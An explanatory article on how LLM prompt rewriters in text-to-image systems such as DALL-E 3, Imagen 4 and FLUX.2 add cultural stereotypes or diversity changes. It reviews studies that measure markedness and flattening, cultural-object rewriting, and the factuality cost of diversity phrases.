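A frozen encoder gives the same prompt the same vectors every time. A rewriter can turn "a bride and groom" into "a bride and groom in Lagos" for one picture and "a bride and groom in Seoul" for the next. The generator then no longer has to fill in the place. If r stands for a possible rewrite, the share of pictures that look like country k is

P(k | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r | prompt) × P(k | r)

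Suppose 90% of the couples a model draws look American. A rewriter that names the United States, Nigeria, Korea and Mexico equally often would cut the share to 25%, if the generator draws the country it is given. This would require no change to the encoder or the generator. But a rewriter that usually adds a white gown and a barn with string lights could push the share above 90%.

A rewriter can also state facts that a generator fails to get from an encoder's vectors. In *WISE*, Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested 20 image models on 1,000 prompts that hint at something without naming it, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". Half were unified systems, typically built on LLMs, but they only partly used their strong understanding of text when making pictures. If a rewriter replaced the phrase with "a violin", the generator would not have to infer the instrument.

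### What commercial rewriters add

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, compared users' prompts with the revised versions that reach the image generator. They tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, which return the revised text to programmers. People who use such systems through a website usually can't see the revision or turn it off.

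The researchers wrote 280 English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", covering 14 areas of life. They submitted each prompt once without a country and in 31 versions that each paired a language with a place, such as the Italian for "a living room in Italy". That made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever the original language. The rewriter has already translated the prompt before it is encoded, so a multilingual text encoder would make little difference in these two systems. T5-XXL, the encoder in DALL-E 3, can't represent Hindi or Chinese script, but it receives the prompt in English. GPT-Image-1.5 kept 52.6% of its revisions in languages other than English.

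The first of the study's two scores, markedness, measures how far naming a place changes the revised text:

markedness = 1 − cos(e(no place), e(place))

Here e is the vector that a sentence encoder produces for the revised prompt. The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers averaged the score over all the prompts for each pairing.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, with places in the Middle East and North Africa close behind. Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern in images, but here it appears in the text before an image is generated.

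The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The baseline prompts are in English, so a Finnish prompt about Finland differs from them in both language and place. Ordinary variation in wording also raises the score, because a rewriter may describe the same living room differently each time. The researchers also point out that high markedness isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Egypt.

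### The same few words in every prompt

The second score, flattening, measures whether a rewriter keeps using the same few local words. Urman and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

1. They listed the content words that each revision added, leaving out the names of countries, cities and landmarks.
2. They scored each word with TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words added often for one place but rarely for others.
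3. Prevalence is the share of a place's added vocabulary that scores above a threshold, set separately for each system.
4. Spread is the share of prompts whose revision added at least one of the place's ten highest-scoring words.

Flattening is the average of prevalence and spread. It was highest for Swiss and Nordic places, reaching 0.55 for Swedish prompts about Finland in GPT-Image-1.5. In these cases only 15–22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77–96% of the revised prompts. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts on almost any subject. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest scores.

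Averaging prevalence and spread fits poorly with the researchers' definition, under which only high values of both indicate flattening. A place with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 averages 0.55, the same as a place with 0.55 on both. The spread figures are better evidence of repetition than the average.

The added words are familiar from tourist brochures. They include "pyramid", "sphinx", "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph" for Egypt, "sombrero", "mariachi", "cactus" and "tacos" for Mexico, and "alps", "chalet", "chocolate" and "fondue" for Switzerland. When the prompt was the Arabic for "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL-E 3's rewriter described a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. For an Australian opposition politician, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

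DALL-E 3 also uses clichés for the United States, including "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". The researchers themselves decided which words were stereotypes, and people from the places concerned might disagree.

In one published example, DALL-E 3 expanded the prompt "a family", which names no place, into an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and a Black, a South Asian and a Middle Eastern child having a picnic in a park with sandwiches and lemonade. The rewriter changed who is in the picture, but the setting would still suit an American advertisement. Counting white faces would therefore show a large improvement even if a test based on houses, food and streets showed none.

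In Lyu and colleagues' test of values, rewriting the prompt also raised the individualism score, by 0.07 in FLUX.2 and 0.13 in HiDream-O1. In one case, HiDream's rewriter turned a prompt about choosing between a family celebration and a personal plan into one about a person standing alone on a mountain.

### Do the added words change the pictures?

A cliché in the picture could come from the rewriter, the image generator or both. In the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the words most distinctive of a place in descriptions of the pictures were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. This overlap doesn't establish that the rewriter caused the clichés, because the generator might have produced the same things even if the revised prompts hadn't mentioned them.

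Urman and colleagues therefore gave original and revised prompts to two models that they could run without a rewriter, SDXL Lightning (a faster version of SDXL) and FLUX.2-dev. They took the revisions from GPT-Image-1.5 and kept the generation settings the same. They used only English prompts about Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, so that differences in the prompt's language would not affect the results. Another AI model, Qwen2.5-VL, described each picture, and the researchers calculated both scores from the descriptions.

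| Flattening | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Mean flattening rose in both models, but the United Kingdom accounts for about half of the rise in SDXL and four-fifths of it in FLUX.2. Some scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread here instead of averaging them, so these scores aren't comparable with those for the revised text.

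The effect is clearer in individual words. The word "union", as in Union Jack, appeared in descriptions of 11.7% of FLUX.2's British pictures with the original prompts and 40.1% with the revised ones. For SDXL, it rose from 2.2% to 18.2%. In descriptions of FLUX.2's Australian pictures, "desert" rose from 0% to 14.3%. India was a partial exception because both models already drew things such as bindis or dhotis with the original prompts.

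Each comparison used the same generator, so this is good evidence that rewriting causes some of the clichés. The evidence that rewriting is especially harmful to non-American places is weaker, because markedness also rose for the United States in both models. In FLUX.2, the median increase was larger for the United States (0.084) than for any of the other three places. Any added detail could move a picture away from the baseline. A control with equally long but culturally neutral additions would show how much of the rise comes from detail alone.

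A smaller follow-up tested Switzerland with prompts in English and three of the country's languages. Revising the prompts again added recognisably local items, such as lederhosen and fondue, and had an effect beyond that of the prompt's language.

### Is FLUX.2 more stereotyped than SDXL?

Even with the original prompts, FLUX.2 had higher flattening than SDXL for all four countries, averaging 0.85 against 0.75. FLUX.2 has an LLM encoder and SDXL has two CLIP encoders, so the result might suggest that an LLM encoder makes pictures of named countries more stereotyped.

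The comparison is weak, though, because it covers four English-speaking contexts and the researchers designed the experiment to compare prompts, not models. The two generators also differ in size, training pictures and sampling method. If the threshold for distinctive words was again set separately for each model, the scores aren't on quite the same scale. The other measure gives the opposite result. With unrevised prompts, SDXL's pictures showed higher markedness than FLUX.2's for every country.

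The encoder may matter more for how closely a model follows the revised prompt. Revision raised median markedness by 0.033 to 0.084 in FLUX.2, but only by 0.003 to 0.028 in SDXL. CLIP's short input limit may cut off the end of a long revision in SDXL, while FLUX.2's LLM encoder can process all of it. If that explains the difference, a better encoder would reproduce a rewriter's clichés more reliably, along with any useful detail.

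### Rewriting to describe an object

Rewriting works better when the language model has a specific object to look up. *Culture-TRIP* tested this with 200 cultural items from eight countries, such as the hangari, a Korean utensil. The system retrieves information from Wikipedia and the web, and the language model LLaMA-3-70B turns it into a prompt. The model then scores the prompt on five criteria, including whether it describes colour and shape and whether it compares the item with something well known. If the total score is too low, the model revises the prompt, up to five times.

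Stable Diffusion 2 generated the pictures, and 66 people ranked four versions for items from a country they knew well. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best. The study also tested a version with only the first three criteria, which the table omits.

| Prompt | Represents the culture | Matches the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 | 2.53 |
| Unedited facts added | 2.53 | 2.66 |
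| Rewritten with all five criteria | 2.18 | 2.30 |

The fully rewritten prompt beat the original in 61% of direct comparisons. The gains were larger for little-known items than for famous ones, which may be because the rewriter replaces names the image model never learned with familiar shapes and materials. Unedited encyclopedia facts made pictures match the description less well, perhaps because many of them have nothing to do with how an object looks.

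Rewriting the prompt can produce a better hangari without new training images or a new encoder. But the user has to name the hangari first, so rewriting doesn't affect the default.

### Rewriting to diversify people

Instructions to diversify do affect the default, but they can also change details that should stay fixed. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, using 756 groups of people from real historical events. In one of their examples, DALL-E 3 drew the Founding Fathers of the United States as people of several racial backgrounds when the prompt asked for diversity.

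The researchers added a fixed phrase to each prompt, such as "from diverse racial groups", and used software to classify the faces. Accuracy is the share of seven racial categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race when the phrase was added, and expresses the study's diversity measure as extra racial groups per picture.

| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy | Extra racial groups per picture |
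|---|---|---|
| None | 64.90% | 1.3 |
| Diversity phrase | 56.63% | 2.0 |
| Diversity phrase and facts stated by a language model | 66.09% | 1.5 |
| Diversity phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 1.0 |

Wan and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 11.03% across the two models tested (DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2), two phrases, and race and gender. That average may contain an error, because the published gender scores for one phrase are identical for the two models. The race results don't have this problem.

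DALL-E 3 also revises prompts automatically, so the images in the first row were probably generated from already revised prompts. This built-in rewriting may have added some of the 1.3 extra groups, though mistakes by the face classifier could also account for some.

Looking up the facts more than made up for the loss of accuracy, but only because a historical event has a correct answer. No single country is correct for "a bride and groom", so someone has to decide which countries a rewriter should name and how often. If it named countries in proportion to their population, about one couple in six would be Indian and one in 25 American. If it went by the user's location, a user in Lagos would mostly get Nigerian weddings, and a user in Ohio would still get American ones.
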